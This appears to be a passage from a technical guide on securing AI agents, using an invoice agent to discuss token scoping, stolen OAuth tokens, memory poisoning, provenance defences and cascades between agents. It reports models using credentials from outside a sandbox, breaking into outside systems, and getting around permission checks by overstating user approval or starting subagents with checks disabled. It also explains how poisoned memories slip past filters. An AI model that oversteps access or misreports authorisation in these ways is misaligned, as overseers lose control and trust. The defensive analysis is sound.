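on behalf of:  clerk 17
acting:        invoice agent
audience:      ledger
scope:         read entry 4711
task:          request 9032
expires:       10:15
```

The authority it carries should be an intersection:

granted = clerk's rights ∩ agent's limits ∩ what the task needs.

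The identity server has its own records of the clerk's rights and the agent's limits, but it relies on the request to specify what the task needs. If the model writes that request, a hijacked model can ask for any access that both the clerk's rights and the agent's limits allow. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should therefore set the request's scope.

If a token leaks, its audience limits where it can be used. If the agent sends its mailbox token to a malicious tool server, the server can't use it on the ledger. The MCP specification also forbids servers from passing a client's token on to another service.

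Scopes are often too coarse for this design. A typical OAuth scope is a short label such as "read invoices", which covers every invoice. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, lets a program ask for structured permissions that can include an amount and a payee. The service has to be able to process these details, and an old ledger probably can't. The company could put a small gateway in front of the ledger to enforce them.

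### Authority at each handover

When an agent passes work to another agent, the recipient should get its own token, with no more authority and no more time than the sender had. If Sₖ is the scope of the token at step k of the chain and Eₖ is its expiry time, the rule is

Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ and Eₖ₊₁ ≤ Eₖ.

Token Exchange leaves these limits to the identity server's policy, so a company that installs it without configuring them may get neither.

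Sotiropoulos describes what can happen when agents share a token instead. A developer's assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. During a handover, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have little authority. An attacker's request then gets that agent to make a private repository public or delete it. Such leaks happen because credentials sit in the model's input, in memory or in tool results, and the harness copies them along with the rest of the text. If the harness keeps tokens outside the model's input and attaches them only when it sends a request, the model has no token to pass on.

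The invoice agent's handover to the payment agent breaks the rule less obviously. Authority grows at that step because only the payment agent holds the bank credential. If the payment agent accepts a proposal as sufficient reason to pay, it becomes a confused deputy. In a safer design, the identity server checks that the clerk has the right to make the payment, then issues a single-use token for that invoice, amount and account. A payment service outside both models uses the bank credential only with such a token.

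### A day-long token and a 15-minute token

Suppose the accounts mailbox holds 60,000 messages, the ledger holds 40,000 entries and the agent processes 100 invoices a day. The company could issue one token each morning for the whole mailbox and ledger, or two 15-minute tokens for each invoice, one for the mailbox and one for the ledger, since they are separate audiences.

| | Day-long token | 15-minute tokens |
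|---|---|---|
| Data within reach | 60,000 messages and 40,000 ledger entries | One message and one ledger entry |
| Longest use after theft | 24 hours | 15 minutes |
| Hijacked agent looks up another supplier | The ledger allows it | The ledger refuses |
| Tokens issued per day | 1 | 200 |

The narrow tokens would largely close path 2, from email to ledger to email, but they would not stop a false invoice that matches a ledger entry.

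They also move the problem to the identity server, which has to decide which ledger entry belongs in the token. The invoice number comes from the email, where an attacker could write a competitor's number. Before it issues the token, the server has to check that the entry belongs to the supplier whose registered address sent the message. It also has to limit how many tokens the agent can request. At one token a second, a hijacked agent that could name any entry would copy the entire ledger in about 11 hours.

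This adds 200 calls a day to the identity server, which is a trivial load. The new dependency matters more, because invoice processing stops within 15 minutes if the server fails. For invoices, a delay of an hour or two is usually tolerable.

### Stolen tokens: the Salesloft Drift case

An attacker who steals a token can send requests straight to the service without tricking the agent. Those requests bypass the harness's filters, argument limits and approval steps.

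This happened on a large scale in August 2025. Many companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to their customer records in Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers stole OAuth tokens tied to Drift, including refresh tokens, which let a thief obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

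News reports often say that 700 organisations were affected. The figure comes from Google's Austin Larsen, whom CyberScoop quotes as saying that Google was "aware of over 700 potentially impacted organizations". He was counting organisations that might have lost data, not confirmed thefts. CyberScoop's own description, "hundreds of Salesforce customers", is safer.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. The revocation came twelve days after the first known use of the stolen tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers also had tokens for Drift's email integration, which gave limited access to some Google Workspace accounts. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google then told customers to treat the tokens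 for Drift's other integrations as compromised too.

The attack didn't require prompt injection, and a more robust model wouldn't have helped. The supplier held the tokens, so the customers' own harnesses and staff weren't the weak point. Customers could, however, control how much each token permitted. A company that buys a hosted invoice agent is in the same position, and should ask the supplier where it keeps tokens, how long they last and whether they work from any computer.

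Controls against theft and controls against a tricked agent overlap only partly:

| Control | Stolen token | Tricked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope and audience | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Short lifetime | Limits the damage, unless the thief also has a refresh token | Helps little if the agent can request another token |
| Binding the token to the agent's private key | Blocks use by anyone without the key | No effect |
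| Policy check in the harness | No effect | Can block the call |
| Limits enforced by the service, such as a cap on exports | Can block the request | Can block the request |

Binding works because the service requires both the token and a fresh proof made with the private key. OAuth has had standards for this for several years. Binding fails if the thief also takes the key, so the key belongs in hardware or a separate key service, not in a file next to the token.

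### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

Agents sometimes find credentials in configuration files, error messages or other programs' memory. Using one may be the shortest way to finish a task, so an agent may do so even if no attacker suggests it.

Anthropic tested for this before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, so that reaching outside was possible, and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from beyond the sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers the results:

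| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement over Mythos 5 is more than twelvefold, while the gap between the two newer models is too small to matter. The sandbox was deliberately weak, so the test measures how often a model takes an opportunity, not how often it could escape a sound sandbox. The percentages also combine credentials with files, so the rate for credentials alone may be lower.

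A rate of 3.1% still means about three uses for every hundred such opportunities. The rate in ordinary work could be higher, because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Before these results, Claude models had already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four cases during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In one case, InfoQ (2026) reports, a prototype model collected credentials from exposed debugging pages and broke into an outside application. The model stopped after it concluded that the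 cloud account had nothing to do with the exercise.

Those models were instructed to attack something, which an invoice agent isn't, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would misuse a key. They are better evidence about controls, because the prototype stopped through its own judgement, after it had broken in. InfoQ reports that Anthropic blamed failures in its operations and harness, including the lack of a filter on outgoing traffic.

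Milder versions occur in everyday use. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model got around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started subagents (helper agents) with their permission checks turned off. These events made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task. They are a good reason to require a token at every handover, because a model can falsely write "the clerk has approved this" but can't forge the identity server's signature.

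The most reliable way to prevent credential abuse is to make sure the agent can't find any credentials. Developers can remove passwords from files the agent can read and keep keys in a separate service. They can also block outgoing connections that the task doesn't need.

### Detecting unusual use

Staff can check for stolen tokens without statistics by comparing two logs. Every request in the ledger's log should match a tool call in the harness's log. A request with no match came from somewhere else, and staff can treat it as a likely theft. The test requires an identifier that both systems record, and a supplier that hosts either system has to share its log.

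Other, less certain signs include a new network address, activity at night, or a bulk export by an account that normally looks up one record at a time. Security Affairs' *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* reports that the Drift thieves exported data in bulk and deleted their query jobs to avoid detection. Logs are therefore useful only if the token that creates the entries can't delete them.

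A tricked agent passes the matching test because it did make the call. Comparing the token's use with the task number inside it is more useful here. Two supplier lookups under one invoice's task number would be suspicious, and so would a ledger query after the agent had reported the task complete.

Decoy credentials can detect both thieves and overeager agents. A company leaves a fake key where an intruder might look, gives it no real access and raises an alarm if anyone tries it. False alarms should be rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key. But an attacker who already holds a working token may never try the decoy.

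Searching old records is much slower. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three break-ins after a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts. The scan had missed a fourth from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the search found no further case as serious.

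### Why revocation can come too late

Revoking a token doesn't always stop it from working. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the identity server. This is fast and works even when the identity server is down, but the check doesn't detect revocation, so the service accepts a revoked token until it expires.

If a stolen token has L hours left, staff need D hours to notice the theft and the revocation takes R hours to reach the service, the thief has access for

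min(L, D + R).

Suppose someone steals the invoice agent's 24-hour token just after the identity server issues it, and staff notice and revoke it three hours later. If the ledger never checks for revocations, the thief keeps access for the full 24 hours. If it checks every five minutes, the thief loses access just over three hours after the theft. With a 15-minute token, the thief has access for at most 15 minutes, even if staff never notice.

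For refresh tokens, L may be months, so D and R matter most. In the Drift case, D + R was about twelve days for the Salesforce connections. Even after a refresh token is revoked, the latest access token may keep working until it expires.

The ledger could check each token with the identity server at every request. This removes most of the lag, but it adds a network call and means the ledger has to refuse all requests when the identity server is unavailable. Alternatively, the identity server can send an alert for each revocation. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a specification for such alerts, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, but both the sender and the receiver have to support it.

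Delegation makes tokens harder to cancel, because a token that an agent obtains through Token Exchange isn't closely tied to the one it was exchanged for. Cancelling the clerk's token may therefore leave the agents' tokens valid. The identity server needs to record which tokens came from which, so that staff can cancel the whole chain.

### Standards for agent identity

Most of the parts exist, but no standard yet covers how to assemble them for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on this in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST uses the paper to ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate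 and control agents that act with little supervision, and to propose a project to adapt existing identity systems to them.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. The feedback and NIST's next steps were the subject of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's four authors. The centre behind the paper normally produces reference designs that companies can copy, built from commercial products. A concept paper is an early step towards such a design, so a company that deploys an agent now has to make its own choices about scopes, lifetimes and logs.

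Adapting existing systems is sensible because a ledger that already accepts OAuth tokens needs fewer changes than one that has to support a new protocol. This works best inside one company, where a single identity server has a record of every clerk and agent. It is harder between companies, because if a supplier's agent starts sending invoices, the customer's identity server has no record of who runs it or what it may do. Registries of agents are meant to supply that information, but Sotiropoulos describes them as having strong support in standards and weak implementations, and calls identity and trust models for agents "emerging but immature".

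## Memory poisoning: when an attack outlasts the session

Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful content in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. Attackers usually do this through indirect prompt injection. A stolen token that expires after 15 minutes is useful to a thief only for that long, but an agent's memory usually has no expiry date, so the planted content can influence the agent for months.

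### Writing, storing, retrieving and acting

Most agents with a memory repeat the same cycle.

1. **Write.** During or after a task, the agent saves a message, a summary of it or some facts taken from it.
2. **Store.** The new entry joins the others, often with no record of who supplied its content.
3. **Retrieve.** When a new task begins, the harness searches memory for entries that resemble the request, by wording, by meaning or both. It adds the best few matches to the model's input.
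4. **Act.** The model treats those entries as reliable background and chooses a tool call.

A planted entry has no effect until a request resembles it, so a false account number may sit unused for months until the supplier's next invoice. If the whole accounts department shares one memory, the clerk whose request triggers the payment may never have seen the attacker's email. A filter on that day's messages won't catch the attack, because the email arrived earlier.

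The attack has to get through every stage, so its chance of success is

P(written) × P(retrieved, once written) × P(acted on, once retrieved).

Attackers can plant three kinds of content in an agent's memory. A **false fact**, such as a changed account number, contains no instruction for a filter to find. A **stored instruction** tells the agent how to behave in future, for example by always copying in a certain address. A **false record of a past success** describes a task the agent supposedly completed, with a harmful shortcut among the steps. This works because many agents save successful tasks as examples and imitate them.

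### What the experiments measured

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) planted false facts and instructions in office assistants. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions about which tools to use. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of past successes.

| | Torres and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Srivastava and He |
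|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Five memory designs on four models, including GPT-5.4-mini | Agents on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | A data analysis agent on GPT-4o |
| Attacker's access | Can send the user an email or calendar invitation | Can hold an ordinary conversation with the agent | Can supply a document whose code the agent runs |
| Main result | Agents saved about 98% of planted entries and acted on about 60% | Agents used the attacker's preferred tool in 97–100% of later tasks | 23 of the 48 records retrieved were poisoned |

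The office assistants are the most similar to the invoice agent. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker. Torres and colleagues also asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injections in the planted text. It flagged 85% of the texts worded as commands, but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. The four models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models may do better against planted instructions, but a plausible false fact contains fewer signs of an attack for them to detect.

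Xu and colleagues found no deviations when memory held only harmless entries, so retrieval alone didn't cause the change in tools. One malicious entry among 100 harmless ones still worked in 92–100% of tasks. The agents' standing instructions told them to put stored preferences above default guidelines, but removing that sentence lowered the success rate only to 94% for two models and not at all for the third. The attack was less reliable when it had to change the order of steps, for instance by putting a transfer before an audit, which worked in 53–69% of tasks.

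In the same experiments, summarising conversations before saving them cut the share of malicious instructions that reached memory to between 61% and 64%, but every instruction that got through still worked. Telling the agent in conversation to stop using the risky tool also failed, because later tasks retrieved the same memory entry. Since each risky tool was a variant of a safe one, the user's task could appear to finish normally.

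In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He measured how often an agent retrieved poisoned records, not how often it then did something harmful. The poisoned records made up 10 of the 110 in memory, but almost half of what the agent retrieved for 12 ordinary data tasks. The attack document supplied all 110 records, including the harmless ones, so an agent with a large memory of its own might retrieve fewer poisoned records.

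### Memory manipulation by real companies

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) shows that ordinary businesses already attempt memory poisoning. Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence an assistant's memory. Typically, a website offers a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

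The figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours others had reported. Its account of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a button clicked weeks earlier is hypothetical.

All 31 senders were real businesses seeking promotion, and free tools let a website add such buttons easily. A threat model for the invoice agent should therefore include honest suppliers with a commercial motive. A supplier that would never send a false invoice might still want the agent to remember that its invoices are always correct.

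Microsoft advises security teams to search email and chat logs for links to AI assistants whose pre-filled text contains words such as "remember" or "trusted source". It also advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. The search is easy to run, but it would miss a false claim in the body of an ordinary email.

### Screening what enters and leaves memory

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built, checks each entry before the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. In the middle of its three settings, a language model scores a proposed entry from 0 to 1 on four points: how identifiable and trusted its origin is (o), how reliable the information is (r), what type of content it is (t) and how useful it will be (u). An instruction scores 1 for type and a fact scores 0. Ordinary code then calculates

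usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and saves the entry only if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6.

These numbers offer little protection against a false bank detail. The scoring guide gives 0.5 for origin to a client's email and 0.1 for type to contact information. If the model scores a supplier's new account number the same way, its vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, far below the limit. Even an outright instruction from a client scores only 0.5 and passes, so the formula mainly stops instructions from strangers.

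The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour and whether anyone can verify it. Code rejects any entry that scores badly on the behaviour check. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first model. When the agent retrieves memories, a separate screen drops entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

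The strictest setting let an average of 15% of the planted entries into memory on three of the four models, and 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Adding the retrieval screen brought the rate of completed attacks below 12% on the three better models and to 20% on Llama. The agents' answers generally matched the reference answers almost as well as before. For the memory design that the paper examines most closely, scores fell by about 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

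The attackers in this test didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition. Even with better weights, an invoice agent couldn't reliably spot a false change of bank details, because suppliers do change banks and a genuine notice can look exactly like a false one. Keeping account numbers in a register that only accounts staff can change takes the decision away from the agent. A clerk should still confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

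Xu and colleagues tested another restriction, which keeps the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate stores and tells the model that the rules take priority. The attack success rate fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one agent framework but only to 58% in another, where it stayed at 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defence still depended on the model following the priority rule after reading both stores.

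### Carrying provenance into the decision to act

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, leave more content in memory and restrict what it can justify. Their system works in four steps:

1. The writer of each entry, such as the user, the agent or a tool, signs it digitally. A permanent log records every entry and deletion.
2. When the agent writes a new entry, the system lists the older entries that were in the model's input as its parents. It gives each parent a weight w from 0 to 1 for its influence on the new entry.
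3. Each entry has a distrust level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. A derived entry takes the highest level among its influential parents.
4. Before a sensitive tool call, such as a payment, a gate checks the entries behind its arguments. It refuses the call if any of them descends from an external source. The agent can still use those entries to answer questions.

The third step follows the rule

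distrust(c) = max { distrust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ },

where τ is a threshold that the company sets.

As in the Amazon Q case, a signature alone isn't enough, because the agent's summary of a malicious email carries the agent's own valid signature. In tests with three types of attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. These were scripted runs without a live model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. In a small live test with gpt-5.3-codex, the agent made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

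The system trusts any entry with no influential parent, so malicious content can lose its label in several ways. The agent might save an entry without recording its parent. An attacker might keep the measured influence below the threshold τ, for example at 0.2 when τ is 0.3. Repeated summarising can also lower the influence. If the weight is 0.9 at the first step and falls by 30% at each later one, it reaches 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22 at the fifth, where the system starts to trust the content.

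Companies can refuse sensitive actions that rely on entries with no recorded parent. In Ouyang and Hou's analysis, this blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which a user had saved a reminder directly. Companies can also give every parent a weight of 1. Distrust then never fades, but a single supplier email in the input marks everything the agent writes from that input as untrusted.

That would be a serious problem for the invoice agent. Most of its supplier memory comes from suppliers, so a gate that refused every payment with an external ancestor would refuse nearly all of them. MemLineage's rules for individual arguments suit this agent better, because they could let an email supply the invoice number but require the account number to come from the company's own register. If the agent proposes a different account, the gate can substitute the registered one and retry. On six banking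 tasks with a deliberately gullible agent, the attack succeeded every time without a defence and never with the gate. The agent completed four of the tasks when the gate could substitute values, and two when the gate could only refuse.

### Why poisoning looks like a fault in the model

Suppose an attacker plants a fake policy document in the memory of a company's reporting agents. Because of it, the agents start to include customer numbers in reports, which the company's rules forbid. The team has received no alerts and finds no sign of an attacker in the log, so it concludes that the model is at fault and retrains or replaces it. The new model reads the same document and also includes customer numbers in its reports.

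Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this the "misattribution gap". They applied three published methods for diagnosing agent failures to 64 failures caused by planted documents. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to it, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's summary states that "the attribution system" blamed the model every time, but only one method did. Content checks didn't help much either. Two of the four safety classifiers flagged nothing, including one trained to detect memory poisoning.

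The paper also argues that a poisoned agent and a badly trained one can produce identical logs, so investigators can't tell them apart by testing the model. That is true only if they leave memory out of the comparison. They can check quickly by repeating the request with an empty memory and the tools disconnected from real systems. If the bad behaviour stops, memory is the likely cause.

Ahad and colleagues find the entry responsible by removing entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and rerunning the task after each removal. The first removal that stops the violation identifies the cause. This method found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. It can fail once the agent has copied the false content into other entries, because removing any single copy leaves the rest in place.

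The paper wrongly cites Microsoft's report as evidence that 31 organisations are stuck in this cycle of retraining. The 31 companies in that report were sending the prompts.

### Recovering from one false bank detail

In its initial design, the invoice agent keeps suppliers' account numbers in its own memory. Suppose an attacker's email leads it to save a false account number for a supplier on 1 June. Over the next three weeks, the agent uses this entry to write three summaries: a supplier profile, a list of recent account changes and a handover note for a colleague. From the profile, it derives a rule that payments to this supplier's new account need no further queries.

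On 22 June, the real supplier complains that nobody has paid its invoice. By then the agent has also saved 240 legitimate entries. Staff have three ways to repair the memory:

| Method | False items left, out of 5 | Legitimate entries lost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the original entry | 4 | 0 | Finding the entry |
| Restore the snapshot from 31 May | 0 | 240 | A copy from before the attack, and knowledge of when the attack began |
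| Delete everything derived from the entry | 0, if the records are complete | 0, but the agent has to rewrite three summaries | A record of what each entry came from |

Deleting the original entry is quick but gives a false sense of safety. The next time the agent looks up the supplier, it may retrieve the profile, pay the thief again and save the false number as a new entry. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that the information has to be deleted from every summary, search index, cached prompt and learned procedure that contains it.

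Restoring the snapshot removes all five false items, including any that staff don't know about. However, the 240 lost entries may include a genuine change of account by another supplier, so the agent could send that supplier's money to a closed account. Last week's copy, from 15 June, wouldn't work because it already contains the false number. If the company keeps snapshots for only two weeks, it has no clean copy left. If it does have one, staff can rebuild the later entries from the original emails, as long as they leave out the attacker's.

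*MemTX* (2026) describes how software can carry out the third method. The software follows the recorded links from the false entry to everything derived from it. It revokes false beliefs and quarantines summaries until the agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It marks tool actions for reversal where possible and logs the others as irreversible, which would include a settled payment to the thief.

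This works only for links that the system recorded. If the agent wrote its rule after reading the profile but the record doesn't mention the profile, the rollback leaves the rule in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a rollback can be judged complete only for the derived items that someone has discovered. Agents that condense their memories without tracking the sources may have already destroyed the links.

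*memorywire* (2026) tested recovery on a memory with 30 poisoned entries. Its score is

harmonic mean (share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return,

so doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. Detectors that examine only content scored 0.036 out of 1, because the planted facts looked plausible. Methods based on provenance and rollback worked much better, but no automatic method could safely remove a malicious instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate entry. Those entries had to go to a person.

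For the invoice agent, the best choice is to delete everything derived from the false entry if the links are on record, and to restore the snapshot if they aren't. In the first case, staff should also search the whole memory for the false account number to find copies that the links missed. The search wouldn't find the rule, which mentions only a "new account", so someone should read every rule the agent has written since 1 June. Staff can then disconnect the payment tool, give the agent one of the supplier's old invoices, and see which account it proposes to pay.

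## Cascades: how one failure spreads between agents

A cascade is a fault or attack that grows as it spreads from one agent or component to others. A false bank detail in the invoice agent's memory is a local problem as long as only that agent reads it. If a purchasing agent and a reporting agent read the same memory, staff have three agents to repair, and each may already have passed the false detail on.

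### Four ways to spread

| What spreads | Example in an accounts department | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | The invoice agent copies text from a supplier's email into its handover note, and the payment agent follows it | Usually |
| False information | The invoice agent misreads 1,500 euros as 15,000, and the reporting agent repeats the figure as fact | No |
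| Authority | The purchasing agent has no right to make payments, so it asks the payment agent, which pays with its own credential | No |
| Overload | The payment agent responds slowly, so other agents repeat their requests and slow it down further | No |

An attacker can start any of these on purpose. The first row includes the word "usually" because agents can also write harmful instructions for each other without an outsider, as happened on a large scale in July 2026.

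False information becomes harder to recognise as it spreads. If the invoice agent later reads the report, it finds its own mistake repeated in what looks like a second source. The recipient's token must not carry more authority than the sender's, and authority grows when a handover breaks this rule.

### A simple model of growth

Suppose each affected agent passes a malicious instruction to k other agents, and each of those accepts it with probability q. An agent that accepts the instruction also passes it on. On average, each affected agent then causes

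R = kq

new cases. If the cascade starts with one agent, the expected number of new cases at hop n is Rⁿ.

With k = 4 and q = 0.4, R is 1.6. The expected number of new cases grows from 1.6 at the first hop to about 10 at the fifth, for a total of about 26 agents, including the first. Halving the number of links to k = 2 lowers R to 0.8, so each hop is expected to bring fewer new cases than the one before. The expected total over all hops is then 1 / (1 − R) = 5 agents, again including the first, which is less than a fifth of the total after five hops with k = 4.

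These are averages. At R = 1.6, a cascade still dies out by chance about 23% of the time, so a company that has seen one die out can't conclude that its design is safe. At R = 0.8, every cascade ends eventually, but the total number of agents reached has a standard deviation of about 8, so some cascades reach far more than the average of five.

The model also shows what each control does:

| Control | Effect | Example, starting from k = 4 and q = 0.4 |
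|---|---|---|
| Fewer links between agents | Lowers k | With two links each, R is 0.8 |
| Authenticated messages | Shut out forged senders | No change if the sender is a genuine agent that an attacker has hijacked |
| Independent checks on content | Lower q | If checks halve q, R is 0.8 |
| A limit on hops | Caps the total | With three hops, about 9 agents instead of 26 by the fifth |
| Circuit breakers, which cut a link after repeated faults | Lower k once faults appear | If they isolate half the affected agents in time, R is 0.8 |

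"In time" means before the affected agent passes anything on. If monitoring catches a failure in time with probability d, then R = kq(1 − d), and in this example d must exceed 37.5% to bring R below 1. An agent can pass on a message within seconds, so an alarm that a person reads an hour later does not increase d.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that every affected agent reaches k agents that the cascade hasn't reached yet. This overstates the spread in a small company, because a cascade can't reach 26 agents if there are only six. The model also assumes that agents accept or reject a message independently, and that k stays fixed. When these assumptions fail, the model can badly understate the spread.

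If all the agents run on the same model, a malicious text that works on one will probably work on the others. In the extreme case, each text works on every agent or on none. Suppose 40% of texts work and each compromised agent passes the text to two others (k = 2). R, the number of new agents each compromised agent compromises, still averages 0.8 across all texts, but a text that works compromises two agents, then four, and reaches 32 new ones at the fifth hop. An attacker with access to the same model can also test texts in advance and send only one that works.

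**Shared memory.** An agent might send messages to only two others but write to a memory that 30 agents read. For anything it writes there, k is 30, and with q = 0.4, R is 12. Agents that the company starts later can also read the entry.

**Shared tool registries.** One altered add-on in a public registry can reach every agent that installs it. Wang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw skill as containing instructions for the model, supporting files such as scripts, and metadata that determines when the agent selects the skill. An attacker could therefore change what a skill does and also alter its metadata so that agents use it more often. A company can reduce k by running its own registry and releasing each update to a few agents first, but this helps only if someone checks how those agents behave before the rest receive the update.

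### One malicious agent in a team

The probability q depends on how a team works. *ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage a single malicious agent can do in different team designs. The benchmark has 1,356 test cases, which combine ordinary tasks in mathematics, coding, science and medicine with 28 attacks. The attacks enter through text an agent reads, the description of an agent's role, or changes to a message between agents. They aim to hijack the team, spoil its answer or steal data.

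An attack counts as successful only if it shows up in the team's final answer, so it usually has to get past other agents. These are the hijacking results for teams running on GPT-4o-mini:

| System | How the agents work together | Hijacked, coding | Hijacked, medicine | Coding tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | Role-play, with a critic | 20% | 0% | 14% |
| AgentVerse | Group discussion, with a critic | 48% | 23% | 58% |
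| AutoGen | Conversation between an assistant and a simulated user | 81% | 47% | 51% |
| Self Consistency | Separate answers, then a vote | 95% | 15% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | Fixed sequence of specialists | 100% | Not reported | 51% |
| LLM Debate | Agents propose and criticise answers | 100% | 25% | 54% |

CAMEL's low rates are misleading because it solved only 14% of its ordinary coding tasks, so it may also have failed to carry out the attacker's tasks. AgentVerse is better evidence that a critic helps, since it solved the most tasks and had the second-lowest hijacking rate in coding. But a critic is also a valuable target. When CAMEL ran on GPT-4o, a malicious critic posed a greater hijacking risk than a malicious agent in any other role.

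A diagram of the links doesn't show how vulnerable a team is. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues kept the links the same and changed only the agents' roles, and an attack that had worked almost every time became largely ineffective. They also propose a measure of spread that a company could use in its own tests:

PVI = Σ (Lₐ / ΣL) × ASRₐ

Here ASRₐ is the attack success rate when agent a is malicious, and Lₐ is the number of steps from that agent to the final answer. An agent three steps away is weighted three times as heavily as one a single step away, because its attack had to survive more handovers.

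Defences built for single agents gave mixed results. Repeating the user's task around untrusted text cut the hijacking of MetaGPT from 79% to 10%, but raised data theft from 60% to 72%. According to the paper, data theft attacks are hidden inside the real task, so repeating the task reinforces them. The benchmark's own defence, ACI-Sentinel, removes everything from an agent's state that the task doesn't need. It cut hijacking of MetaGPT to zero and data theft to 10%. In AgentVerse, however, attacks that spoil the answer succeeded 74% of the time with ACI-Sentinel and 60% without it.

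The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model, all of which are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The differences between designs are more useful, though newer models could change those too. The more capable GPT-4o was no safer than GPT-4o-mini.

### Why agents that vote can fail together

Voting is a weaker check when agents tend to make the same mistakes. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

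Agents that run on the same model tend to share its blind spots. Using different models helps with this, but it doesn't help when they all read the same false document. For example, three different models could correctly report that a forged letter gives a new bank account number. Debate can make the problem worse, because agents read each other's answers before they settle on one.

Self Consistency's results suggest that how answers are counted also matters. One malicious agent rarely won in medicine, where many questions are multiple choice, but nearly always won in coding. A likely reason is that ordinary code can count identical short answers, but long programs are rarely identical, so something has to read and combine them.

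A second check adds much more when it uses different evidence, as the ledger comparison and the clerk's call to the supplier do, than when a second agent reads the same email.

### When agents leave the checking to others

Checks can also disappear when nobody is attacking. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of the same model on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the data made it impossible to do both. The team had a manager agent, which divided the work, and eight coding agents.

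Five Claude models were tested. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

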